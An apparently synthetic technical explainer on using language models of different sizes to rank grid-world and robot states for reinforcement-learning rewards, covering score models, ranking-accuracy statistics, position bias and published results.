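# How accurately language models of different sizes rank states, and whether repeated queries can make up for a weaker model

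## How a language model's rankings of states become a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. One way to produce the reward is to show a language model pairs of states from a task, ask which state in each pair is closer to the goal, and fit a reward function to a few thousand answers. The quality of the reward function depends on how often the language model orders the states correctly.

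In a standard test puzzle, a wall divides a small grid of squares into two rooms. The agent and a key are in one room, and the goal, a green square, is in the other. The door between them is locked, so the agent must fetch the key, open the door and walk to the goal. In MiniGrid, a collection of such environments, Farama Foundation's *Door Key* sets the reward at zero for failure and at 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for success, so an agent that reaches the goal on step 40 of an allowed 100 earns 0.64.

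This reward is correct but hard for an agent to learn from. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so it receives zero until it completes the whole chain by luck. An episode that ends with the door open and the agent two squares from the goal earns zero, the same as an episode spent turning in circles. Rewards of this kind are called sparse.

### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

The obvious remedy is reward shaping, which means rewarding the agent for progress along the way, but it can make stalling more rewarding than reaching the goal. Suppose a designer adds 0.1 for every step on which the agent holds the key. This looks reasonable because holding the key is better than not holding it, but the learning algorithm maximises the total reward over the episode. Holding the key for most of 100 steps brings nearly 10 points, while reaching the goal adds less than 1 and ends the episode,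 so the best policy is to pick up the key and stand still.

Experts make mistakes of this sort too. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners, and 92% of them had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They also asked 30 experts to train an agent in a simple grid where it must drink before it can eat and should spend as much time as possible not hungry. In 53% of cases, the behaviour that maximised the expert's reward differed significantly from what the expert intended. Booth and colleagues attribute this partly to the confusion in the key example. The experts tended to treat a reward as a judgement of how good each state and action was, whereas the algorithm adds the rewards up.

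The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) uses the same game to warn that shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning, roughly, that they reward the change in a score assigned to each state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes reward design as an important challenge in many practical applications.

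### Comparisons in place of numbers

A person who cannot write down a good reward can often still tell which of two attempts went better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) based a training method on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, a neural network learned a reward function from their choices, and the agent trained on that function. Each task required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

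Researchers then began using language models to make the comparisons. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labels with a model's labels for summaries and dialogue. It credits Bai and colleagues (2022) with first using AI feedback this way. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback; RLAIF replaces the human with AI.) *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to an agent that plays NetHack, a complex dungeon game, by having a language model compare the short messages that the game displays. Its motivating example is also a key and a locked door. An agent that finds a key for the first time can't tell that it matters, but any person would pick it up, and the text used to train language models is full of that sort of common sense.

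*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the field, describes replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer to another with the probability that a model does. How well this works depends on how closely the two probabilities agree and how the model's bias affects later training. For summaries and dialogue, the model's preferences are compared with human ones. The grid allows a stricter test because the rules of the puzzle determine the right order.

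### The four steps

*Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) samples pairs of states, has a language model rank the two states in each pair, and trains a small network on the answers. It then trains the agent on a reward derived from that network. The paper applies this method to grids with zero, one or two locks and to three simulated robot-control tasks.

A state pair is two situations from the same task. Lin and colleagues draw pairs of consecutive states at random from the environment, so a single action separates the two. For example, the agent may stand beside the key with empty hands in one state and hold the key in the next. They collect 2,500 pairs for the grid with no locks, 3,500 for the grid with one and 6,000 for the grid with two. This method requires a simulator that can produce such pairs on demand, which a robot in a real kitchen does not have. Klissarov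 and colleagues take their pairs from recordings of earlier play, and the two states need not be consecutive.

Each pair then goes to the ranker, the language model (or, where the states are images, the vision-language model) that has to decide which state is better. Lin and colleagues take the layout of their prompt from Lee and colleagues: a description of the task, a worked example with its reasoning, the pair in question and a closing question. A shortened version for the key-and-door grid might read:

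> An agent moves on a grid. It must pick up the key, unlock the door and reach the green square. Decide whether a move brings it closer to finishing. For example, suppose the agent stands next to the key with empty hands before the move and holds the key after it. The door cannot open without the key, so this is progress, and the answer is Yes. Now suppose the agent already holds the key, and a move takes it from three squares away from the locked door to four. Is this a good move? Answer Yes or No.

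The correct answer is "No", which ranks the earlier state above the later one. Lin and colleagues define "Yes" in their appendix as a vote for the first state, but their sample prompt asks whether the transition from the first state to the second is good, so "Yes" must favour the second. Anyone who reuses the prompt with the appendix's definition will train an agent to move away from the goal.

There are other ways to record the model's answer. Klissarov and colleagues let the model choose neither message when it has no clear preference. Lee and colleagues use the probabilities the model assigns to the answers "1" and "2", which distinguishes a 60–40 preference from a 99–1 preference. They also show the model every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and average the two results, because a model may favour whichever candidate it reads first.

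Checking the ranker requires a ground truth, the ordering that the experimenter takes as correct. In the grid, a rule can provide it: without the key, fewer steps to the key is better; with the key, fewer steps to the door; and after the door, fewer steps to the goal. In other tasks, the ground truth may come from a known distance to the goal or from a hand-written dense reward, which gives a reward at every step. Ranking accuracy is the share of state pairs that the ranker puts in the same order as the ground truth. With two possible answers and no ties, random guessing would average 50%.

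### From answers to scores

The ranker compares pairs of states, but the agent needs a number for each state it reaches, including states that never appeared in a pair. A score model, which is a small neural network trained on the ranker's answers, provides this number. It takes a single state and returns a higher number for better states. For two of the robot tasks, Lin and colleagues use a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, far smaller than a language model with billions of parameters.

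Nobody tells the network what the scores should be. The link between scores and answers is the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 for deriving a scale from paired comparisons. Write s(a) and s(b) for the scores of states a and b. The probability that b ranks above a is then

P(b ≻ a) = exp(s(b)) / [exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b))] = sigmoid(s(b) − s(a)),

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the score model gives 0.5 to the agent standing empty-handed beside the key and 1.5 to the agent holding it. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the ranker will prefer the second state 73% of the time. A difference of 2 would make it 88%, and equal scores 50%. Adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, since only the difference enters the formula. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess,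 where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

Training consists of adjusting the network until its predicted probabilities fit the answers. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. With y = 1 if the ranker put b first and y = 0 if it put a first, the loss over N answers is

L = −(1/N) Σ [ y log P(b ≻ a) + (1 − y) log P(a ≻ b) ].

In the example, an answer in favour of holding the key contributes −log 0.73, or about 0.31. The opposite answer contributes −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and pushes the two scores together and then into the opposite order. The formula doesn't include the ground truth, so the training procedure treats a wrong answer from the ranker like any other data.

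Some versions allow for mistaken or undecided answers. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that a human rater answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. Klissarov and colleagues count a "neither" as half a vote for each option, which brings the two scores closer together.

Once the score model exists, there are two ways to order a pair of states. Direct ranking uses the ranker's own answer on that pair, while the other method scores both states and puts the higher-scoring one first. The two can disagree because a single set of scores may not be able to reproduce all of the ranker's thousands of answers. For example, if a scores above b and b above c, then a must score above c, even if the ranker put c above a.

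In the last step, the score model evaluates each state the agent reaches, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent on the resulting reward. The reward may be the current state's score (a direct reward) or the new state's score minus the previous one's (a potential-difference reward). In both cases, the language model has already finished its ranking. Lin and colleagues' learning curves for the grid with one lock run to 180,000 steps, while the score model needed 3,500 ranked pairs. Calling the language model at every step would have taken about fifty times as many queries. Lee and colleagues also test a version for text in which the language model replaces the trained reward model and grades each output from 1 to 10 during training. This keeps the feedback current as the agent changes but requires a call for every output.

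### Whether more queries can replace a better model

The cost of ranking is the number of pairs, times the number of answers per pair, times the price of an answer. A small model costs less per answer than a large one but errs more often. Suppose the large model costs ten times as much per answer, an invented but plausible figure. The money for one answer from it on each of 3,500 pairs would then buy ten answers per pair from the small model. Whether those extra answers can make up for the small model's lower accuracy is still an open question. *MARS-RA* (2026), a method that uses a model's comparisons to divide credit among cooperating agents, reports experiments that vary both the model and the number of comparisons.

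An experimenter can collect extra answers through repeated queries or pooled queries. With repeated queries, the experimenter asks the same ranker about the same pair several times. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a Yes one time and a No the next. The experimenter can then take a majority vote or pass all the answers to the score model. With pooled queries, the experimenter combines answers from other models, other wordings of the prompt, the same pair in reverse order, or related pairs.

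How much voting or pooling can help depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a small model sometimes miscounts the squares between the agent and the door, with counts that may be too high or too low. This is random error, which changes from one query to the next, and voting can remove it as long as the right answer is the more frequent one. Now suppose the model goes by straight-line distance to the green square and ignores the lock. Whenever the key lies in the opposite direction, the model will rank a step towards the key as a step backwards nearly every time. This is systematic error, and voting will almost always return the same wrong answer. Such a model has high consistency, meaning that it gives the same answer each time it sees the same pair, even when that answer is wrong. Pooling can still help with these pairs if the other models or prompts do not share the mistake.

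## Measuring how often a model ranks correctly

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy on 1,000 state pairs from each of their three grids in *A Reward Analysis of Reinforcement Learning from Large Language Model Feedback*, the workshop version of *Navigating Noisy Feedback*. They had no ground truth for the robot tasks, so they give no accuracy for those. The number of correct rankings depends on which pairs the experimenter draws, how the question is worded and what counts as correct.

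On the key-and-door grid, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Draw about 1,000 pairs of the kind that the reward will have to tell apart. Keep them separate from the examples in the prompt and from the score model's training pairs.
2. Fix the correct order of each pair before querying the ranker. In a small grid, a program can count the fewest actions left to the goal from each state.
3. Set aside pairs that the ground truth ties, such as a move into a wall that leaves the agent where it was.
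4. Put each pair to the ranker twice, with the states in reverse order the second time.
5. Decide in advance how to score a "neither" and an answer that nobody can interpret.
6. Compute the accuracy with an interval, then split it by difficulty.

The rule for ties can change measured accuracy a great deal, and leaving ties out can overstate the accuracy of a model that ties often. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares two ways of obtaining preferences from GPT-5 on the same 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. When the model scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, it gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs. It agreed with the reference labels on 75.2% of the remaining pairs, but its accuracy over all pairs was 60.5% when each tie counted as half a correct answer, the average score for a coin toss. When the model saw both answers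 together and chose between them, it tied on only 3.9% of pairs, and its accuracy was 81.1% without ties and 80.6% with ties counted as half.

### How precise the figure is

Suppose a ranker orders 540 of 1,000 pairs correctly, which is the lowest accuracy in Lin and colleagues' results. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent pairs is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.54 × 0.46/1000) ≈ 0.016.

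The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 0.51 to 0.57, so the ranker is probably only slightly better than random guessing. A ranker that always got 8% of the pairs right and chose at random on the rest would also average 54%. With only 100 pairs, the interval would run from 0.44 to 0.64 and include 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many pairs.

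This formula fails when accuracy is near 100%. If a ranker gets all 1,000 pairs right, the standard error is zero, even though the ranker could still get the next pair wrong. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) base their intervals on an old correction that adds two successes and two failures to the count. With that correction, the interval in this example runs from about 99.5% to 100%.

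The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Asking in both orders produces 2,000 answers but only 1,000 pairs, so the experimenter should average the two answers for each pair before computing the interval. Pairs from the same episode share a layout, and a ranker that misreads it may get many of them wrong. Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 50 episodes, 20 from each, and errors within an episode have a correlation of 0.2. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the interval around 54% widens to 47–61%. Landesberg handles this problem in text by resampling whole prompts, with all their answers, 1,000 times and measuring how much the result varies. On a grid, the experimenter can resample whole episodes.

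### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Suppose ranker A gets 760 of 1,000 pairs right and ranker B gets 790. If each ranker were tested on its own random set of pairs, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.7 to +6.7 percentage points. B might be better, or its pairs might have been easier.

If both rankers answered the same 1,000 pairs, the experimenter can count where they differ. Suppose both are right on 740 pairs, both are wrong on 190, only A is right on 20, and only B is right on 50. The 930 pairs on which they do equally well don't show which is better. The other 70 put B ahead by 3 percentage points, and the interval for that difference narrows to between 1.4 and 4.6 points. It narrows this much because the two rankers mostly fail on the same pairs. If their errors were unrelated, using the same pairs would narrow the interval very little, but it would still ensure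 that neither ranker got an easier set.

### When the ground truth is wrong

The ground truth may itself contain mistakes. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended the ranking method to teams of agents. In one of its environments, Victim-Rubble, a green agent heals victims and an orange agent clears rubble. Two pieces of rubble block the way to one victim, and a third blocks nothing. The human ranking rule always sends the orange agent to the blocking rubble first. This is usually sensible, but a half-trained agent may end up next to the harmless piece, and clearing it then is quicker than coming back later. The rule still ranks this as a move to a worse state.

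Agents trained on GPT-4o's rankings learned slightly faster in this environment than agents trained on the rule's rankings. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the flaw in the rule. They trained only three agents with each method, so the difference is weak evidence that GPT-4o ranked better overall, although the harmless rubble example does show that the rule is sometimes wrong.

If a rule misorders 5% of pairs, a perfect ranker will score only 95% against it. A ranker that orders 90% of pairs correctly will score about 86% if its errors are independent of the rule's, and one that makes exactly the rule's mistakes will score 100%. The simplest check is to have a person read the pairs on which a strong ranker and the rule disagree and judge which is right. If they disagree on 50 pairs out of 1,000, one person can do this in an afternoon.

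### How difficulty moves the figure

A ranker's measured accuracy can vary widely depending on how far apart the two candidates are. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5's accuracy in direct comparisons rose from 66.3% when the reference labels put the two answers close together to 94.1% when the gap was large. This range may cover only the 3,662 pairs whose answers had tied when scored separately, because Landesberg reports it straight after a result for those pairs. The candidates were text answers, not states, but there is no obvious reason why states should behave differently.

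By this standard, most of Lin and colleagues' consecutive states are hard pairs. In the sample prompt, the only change is that the agent moves from square (2, 4) to (2, 5), leaving it one step from the next passage instead of two. A pair in which the agent picks up the key is also one action apart but should be much easier, so it makes sense to report accuracy separately for ordinary moves, key pickups and door openings. This takes more pairs, because a group of 250 has a confidence interval of about six percentage points either way when accuracy is near 54%.

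Adding easy pairs raises average accuracy without improving the ranker. When Landesberg compared only answers of similar quality, the judge's separate scores put 67.6% of the untied pairs in the right order. Including comparisons with deliberately unhelpful answers raised this to 88.2%. The judge got 98.2% of these easy comparisons right, so they must have made up about two thirds of the mixed set.

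A potential-difference reward depends on single steps, so the hard figure is the relevant one. A ranker could reliably place states near the goal above states near the start and still do no better than chance on single steps. Landesberg found a similar gap in text. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all prompts, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the apparent agreement came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were poor.

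### Questions that favour one answer

A language model asked whether a move is good may tend to answer "Yes" whatever the move, and Lin and colleagues' sample prompt somewhat encourages this. The one worked example ends in "Yes", and the correct answer to the question that follows is also "Yes", because the agent moves from (0, 6) to (0, 5) and its distance to the passage at (3, 5) falls from four to three. A model that copied the answer from the example would get this question right.

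Overall accuracy can hide such a bias, so the experimenter computes two rates: sensitivity, the share of good moves that the ranker calls good, and specificity, the share of bad moves that it calls bad. Lee, Zeng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.9 and whose specificity is 0.7. Such a ranker would score 80% on a set with equal numbers of good and bad moves. If 90% of the moves were good, it would score 88%, while a ranker that always answered "Yes" would score 90%.

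The two rates also make it possible to correct the overall share of "Yes" answers. If this ranker calls 60% of moves good, the true share is

(0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50.

This correction gives the right total but does not identify which "Yes" answers are wrong, which matters because the score model learns from the individual answers. For moves that the agent can undo, the experimenter can also ask about the reverse move. Exactly one of the two moves should be good, so if the ranker answers "Yes" to both, one of those answers is wrong.

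Asking a model which of two states is better avoids the lean towards "Yes" but allows position bias, a preference for the state listed first or the one listed second. If the experimenter always lists the later state second, and most moves are good, a model that always picks the second state will look accurate. Asking about each pair in both orders lowers that model's score to 50%.

### Separating position bias from other errors

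Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, tried to measure position bias without ground truth. Six language models compared texts two at a time, in both orders. The texts were 100 advertising slogans, 100 short poems, 100 academic abstracts, and 100 texts of each of two kinds of gibberish.

Li fits two statistical models of the errors. Under uniform error, the language model is wrong with the same probability ε whichever text comes first. The answers to the two orders are both right with probability (1 − ε)², both wrong with probability ε², and contradictory with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Under positional bias, the language model has one error rate when the better text comes first and another when it comes second. One query in each order cannot show which rate is which, because swapping the two rates leaves the probabilities of these three outcomes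 unchanged. Li therefore asks up to three times in each order and includes unequal counts, such as three answers in one order and one in the other.

To estimate error rates, Li adds up each text's wins minus its losses. If a model never erred, the totals for N texts would be N − 1, N − 3 and so on down to 1 − N. Errors narrow the spread of these totals. Li simulates comparisons at many error rates and chooses the rates that narrow the spread by the observed amount.

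When ChatGPT (GPT-4.1 mini) compared poems, the uniform estimate was 13.0%, and the positional estimates were 15.5% with the better poem first and 10.0% with it second. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the uniform estimate was 4.0%, and the positional estimates were 4.5% and 4.0%, in the same order. Most estimates for meaningful texts were below 20%, although Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 40% on slogans. For gibberish, where neither text is clearly better, the uniform estimates ranged from about 20% to 50%. Li concludes that the two positional rates are generally close to each other and to the uniform rate.

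At least some of these estimates are too low. ChatGPT contradicted itself on 39% of the poem pairs when the order changed. If one poem in each pair really is better, each contradiction contains exactly one wrong answer, so at least 19.5% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, well above the estimate of 13.0%. Claude contradicted itself on 13.8% of pairs, so by the same reasoning its error rate was at least 6.9%, compared with an estimate of 4.0%. Half the contradiction rate is therefore a minimum for the error rate, and anyone can compute it without fitting a model.

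The method can also miss position bias. Qwen 2.5 chose the same position in both orders for 99.9% of one set of gibberish pairs. This is almost pure position bias, with an error rate near 0% when the better text is in the favoured position and near 100% when it is not. Li's search only considers error rates up to 50%, and it returned 40.5% and 40.0% for the two positions, which looks like no position bias. On meaningful texts, Qwen contradicted itself on only 11% to 20% of pairs. Position seems to decide the answer when the model can't tell which text is better, which may often happen when a weak ranker compares two states one square apart.

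Li also found that removing the instruction that cast the model as an expert evaluator raised DeepSeek's estimated error on slogans from 14% to 33.5%. Accuracy should therefore be measured for each combination of model and prompt.

### Consistency and accuracy

Without ground truth, Li's method cannot detect a consistent mistake. A model that ranked all 100 poems exactly backwards would produce a perfect ladder and an estimated error of zero.

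Two hypothetical rankers, A and B, each rank the same 100 pairs twice and are right 70% of the time. A's errors are random, so its second answer is right 70% of the time whether or not its first was. B's errors are systematic, so it repeats every answer. The table gives the number of pairs for each combination of right and wrong answers.

| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
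| Second answer right | A: 49, B: 70 | A: 21, B: 0 |
| Second answer wrong | A: 21, B: 0 | A: 9, B: 30 |

A gives the same answer twice on 58 pairs, and B does so on all 100. Someone who saw only the answers would trust B more, although the two are equally accurate and voting would correct only A's errors. Lin and colleagues define a ranker's confidence in an ordering as the share of repeated queries that return it. By that definition, B has 100% confidence in the wrong ordering of 30 pairs.

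### Signs of a bad measurement

Several warning signs are visible in the results or in a short description of the method:

- The accuracy is far below 50%. A ranker that gets 300 of 1,000 pairs right has not been unlucky. The program has probably read its answers the wrong way round.
- The ground truth scores less than 100% against itself. In the workshop paper's accuracy table, it scores 69% on the grid without locks while Llama-3 8B, the weakest model, scores 100%, so the two column headings have evidently changed places.
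- The accuracy is close to the share of pairs for which "Yes", or the state listed first, is the right answer.
- The ranker keeps choosing the same position when both states are identical.
- The experimenter gives a percentage but not the number of pairs, ties and discarded answers.
- The test pairs lie many steps apart, but the agent will earn its reward one step at a time.
- The experimenter tried several prompts on the test pairs and reported the best score. Some of that score is luck, and accuracy on new pairs will probably be lower.

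## Ranking accuracy by model size and capability

In 2024, Lin and colleagues gave four language models identical prompts asking which of two neighbouring states in a small grid was closer to the goal. GPT-4 answered almost without error. Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was close to guessing once the grid contained a locked door.

### Three grids and four models

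The NoLock, Lock and MultiLock grids have zero, one and two locked doors, respectively. Each door needs its own key, and the positions of the agent, the goal and any keys change with every episode.

The table gives the accuracy of the direct rankings. (Score models trained on the same answers ranked up to 13 points better.)

| Ranker | NoLock | Lock | MultiLock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69% | 54% | 58% |
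| Mixtral | 76% | 65% | 60% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 99% |

With 1,000 independent pairs, the 95% interval is about ±3 points for Llama-3 8B and Mixtral, and ±2 points or less for the other two models. The order of the models is therefore reliable in NoLock and Lock, but Mixtral's 2-point lead over Llama-3 8B in MultiLock could be due to chance.

When Lin and colleagues collected one answer per pair, the rankings of GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B were accurate enough for agents to learn Lock and MultiLock, but those of Mixtral and Llama-3 8B were not. The accuracy that an agent needs in Lock is probably between Mixtral's 65% and Llama-3 70B's 89%, but none of the four models fell within that range to narrow it further.

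### What a locked door changes

Without a lock, the state fewer steps from the goal is better in nearly every pair. A lock requires the ranker to work out which stage the agent has reached before comparing distances.

A ranker that ignores the lock and goes by the distance to the green square ranks every pair correctly once the door is open. Before that, it is right only when the key or the door happens to lie in the same direction as the goal, say half the time. If a third of the pairs come from after the door has opened, its accuracy is

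1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 ≈ 67%.

Mixtral's 65% in Lock is close to this, but the match is weak evidence that Mixtral made this mistake. It ranked only 76% of pairs correctly in NoLock, where the rule works, so it must also have made other kinds of errors.

From NoLock to Lock, accuracy fell by 15 points for Llama-3 8B, 11 for Mixtral, 4 for Llama-3 70B and 2 for GPT-4. Llama-3 8B's error rate rose from 31% to 46%, Mixtral's from 24% to 35% and Llama-3 70B's from 7% to 11%, so each of these three models made roughly one and a half times as many errors in Lock as in NoLock. The smaller models lost more points because their error rates were already higher in NoLock.

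For training a reward, the difference in percentage points matters more than the relative difference. At 54% accuracy, the score model has little to learn from because 46% of the answers it receives are wrong, compared with 11% at 89% accuracy.

Adding a second lock did not clearly make ranking harder. Mixtral scored another 5 points lower in MultiLock than in Lock, but the other three models scored 1 to 4 points higher, which is within the margin of error. This is possibly because a second lock adds stages without making any single comparison more complicated. The ranker still has to identify the current stage and measure one distance.

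The grids also differ in layout and prompt text, so the lock may not explain the whole drop from NoLock. A better test would compare accuracy on Lock pairs from before and after the door opens. If accuracy were low before and high after, the intermediate steps would be the likely cause.

### Parameters in total and parameters at work

Comparing the two Llama-3 models, which Meta released together in April 2024, is the fairest test of size in the table. The larger model has nearly nine times as many parameters, and its ranking accuracy was 24 points higher in NoLock, 35 in Lock and 32 in MultiLock.

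Mixtral is harder to place by size because it is a mixture of experts. Each of its layers contains eight alternative blocks, and a small routing network sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only two of them. The model has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion of them for any one token.

A rough calculation suggests that Mixtral performed much more like a 13-billion-parameter model than a 47-billion-parameter one. If accuracy rises by the same amount with every doubling in size between Llama-3 8B and Llama-3 70B, a model with 13 billion parameters would close about 22% of the accuracy gap between the two, and a model with 47 billion would close about 82%. Mixtral closed 29% of the gap in NoLock, 31% in Lock and 6% in MultiLock.

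Mixtral's shortfall could also come from an older or weaker training recipe, since it came out four months before Llama 3, from a different company with different training data. Separating the two explanations would require comparing mixture and ordinary models trained on the same data. Results from GPT-4 can't settle the question because OpenAI has not published its size.

These models are outdated, so their percentages are not a sound basis for choosing a ranker now. The grids have also become too easy to reveal differences between strong models. GPT-4 made at most 2 errors per 100 pairs, so even a perfect ranker could improve on it by no more than 2 percentage points. Lin and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work.

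### Newer models and camera images

More recently, *MARS-RA* (July 2026) tested five models that can read images. The ranker receives one camera image from each of two robots at the same moment and judges which robot is contributing more to the team, or declares a tie. Because it compares agents rather than states of the task, the results are only indirect evidence about state ranking.

The robots perform three simulated tasks. In Pass Gate, two robots must go through a narrow doorway without colliding. In Herd Sheep, three robots drive a flock into the next room, and the sheep avoid the robots, stay together and sometimes wander off. In Collect Ball, four robots pick up all the red balls in a room. The ground truth is a dense reward that the simulator computes for each robot from information the cameras don't show.

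The table gives the accuracy of each model in percent, with its standard error.

| Ranker | Pass Gate | Herd Sheep | Collect Ball | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65 ± 9 | 83 ± 6 | 68 ± 4 | 72 ± 6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63 ± 4 | 77 ± 10 | 70 ± 3 | 70 ± 4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 48 ± 4 | 62 ± 8 | 46 ± 15 | 52 ± 5 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 42 ± 11 | 54 ± 2 | 40 ± 6 | 45 ± 4 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 37 ± 18 | 49 ± 13 | 42 ± 10 | 43 ± 3 |

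The two commercial models are well ahead. GPT-5.1's average is 20 points above Qwen3-VL 8B's, about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference if the two measurements are independent. Within the Qwen family, accuracy rises with size, but the gains are small compared with the standard errors. The 8B model leads the 2B by 9 points, about 1.5 standard errors, and the 2B scored higher than the 4B in Collect Ball.

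It is unclear whether the smallest models beat random guessing, because *MARS-RA* does not state how a tie counts towards accuracy. When the method turns answers into scores, a tie gives each robot half a win. If accuracy follows the same rule, random guessing averages 50% and Qwen3-VL 2B does worse than that. If a tie instead counts as an error whenever the dense reward differs between the robots, picking at random among "first", "second" and "tie" gets about 33%, and Qwen3-VL 2B does 10 points better. The paper's measure of how well the fitted scores predict new answers supports the second reading, because its random baseline is 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3, which implies three equally likely outcomes.

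The missing rule also affects the comparison between models. Suppose Qwen3-VL 2B declared a tie on 20% of pairs and every tie counted as an error. Its 43% accuracy would then correspond to 54% on the pairs it did rank (43 of every 80), while ties would not lower the score of a model that never declared one. Reporting each model's share of ties would resolve this.

The models also ranked different pairs. *MARS-RA* measured accuracy during training, while each model's rankings were shaping the behaviour of its own team. Robots trained with a good ranker soon move purposefully, while those trained with a poor one may keep bumping around in a corner. The 20-point difference could therefore partly reflect how hard each model's pairs were to rank.

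A model of any size would still make some errors. The models erred most often when all the robots faced a wall, so that neither image showed a team-mate or the goal. If one image showed either, the models could still judge correctly. In these cases, a second camera might improve accuracy more than a larger model would.

Accuracy also appears to depend on the setting. To prepare for a trial with real robots, *MARS-RA* rebuilt a scanned room in the simulator and trained two robots on Pass Gate there. Qwen3-VL 8B ranked 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 48% in the original version of the task. This 23-point rise is larger than the 17-point gap between Qwen3-VL 8B and GPT-5.1 on the original Pass Gate. The scanned room may look more like the photographs in the model's training data. But the experiment also used 16 comparisons per decision, and the 71% may be the accuracy of the combined answers,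 so the setting may not explain the whole rise.

All five models date from 2025. Neither *MARS-RA* nor the earlier studies tested a model released in 2026, so their figures cannot show how well current models rank states.

### GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on robot movements

*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares a large and a small model from the same company. Its method, RL-SaLLM-F, trains a simulated robot arm on tasks from the MetaWorld collection. The language model reads two ten-step recordings, which give the positions of the gripper, the object and the target as lists of coordinates. It answers 1 or 2 for the better recording, or 0 if it is unsure or sees no significant difference. The correct answer is the recording with the higher total on MetaWorld's hand-written reward.

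Tu and colleagues compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on one task, opening a drawer. GPT-4o's labels were significantly more accurate, and the agent trained on them performed better. GPT-4o also declared more ties, which Tu and colleagues interpret as caution about recordings that are nearly alike.

The ties may account for some of the gap in label accuracy. Suppose two rankers would each get 60 of 80 easy pairs and 10 of 20 hard pairs right. The first answers every pair and scores 70%. The second declares a tie on the hard pairs and scores 75% if ties are left out. But GPT-4o's rankings also led to a better agent, which suggests that GPT-4o had a real advantage. Declining hard pairs can itself be useful, because a tie harms a score model less than a wrong answer does.

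The results for GPT-4o-mini alone show how much accuracy depends on the pairs being compared. Early in training, most recordings are failures. In one pair from a button-pressing task, the gripper drifts upwards in one recording and backwards to the left in the other, and neither gets near the button. Tu and colleagues point out that even a person would struggle to say which attempt was better. When they used GPT-4o-mini's answers directly in this task, the answers matched the ground truth on 58.2% of pairs, and the agent performed poorly throughout.

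Tu and colleagues then asked about each pair in both orders and kept only the consistent preferences, which raised accuracy to 64.8%. They also had GPT-4o-mini write an imaginary recording that showed better performance than the real ones, and added it to the reward's training data. Accuracy on the real recordings rose again, to 72.3%, although neither the ranker nor the ranking prompt had changed. They attribute this gain to the agent learning faster and producing more varied recordings, which were easier to tell apart. The same addition raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points in three other tasks.

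A ranker's accuracy can rise by more than 7 points because the agent it trains has improved, so a fair comparison of two models needs a fixed set of recordings from early, middle and late training.

### When the larger model trains the slower agent

In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 70B and Llama-3.1 8B to rank states for teams of agents. They plotted how quickly the teams learned instead of measuring ranking accuracy. Learning speed is an indirect measure of accuracy, since a few ranking errors at a crucial step may harm learning more than many errors elsewhere.

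The order of the models changed from task to task. In Two-Switch, two agents must divide two switches between them to unlock a door. GPT-4o's team reached the best possible return within 250,000 steps, Llama-3.1 70B's team learned more slowly, and Llama-3.1 8B's team learned nothing useful. In Victim-Rubble, where one agent heals victims and the other clears rubble, all three teams succeeded.

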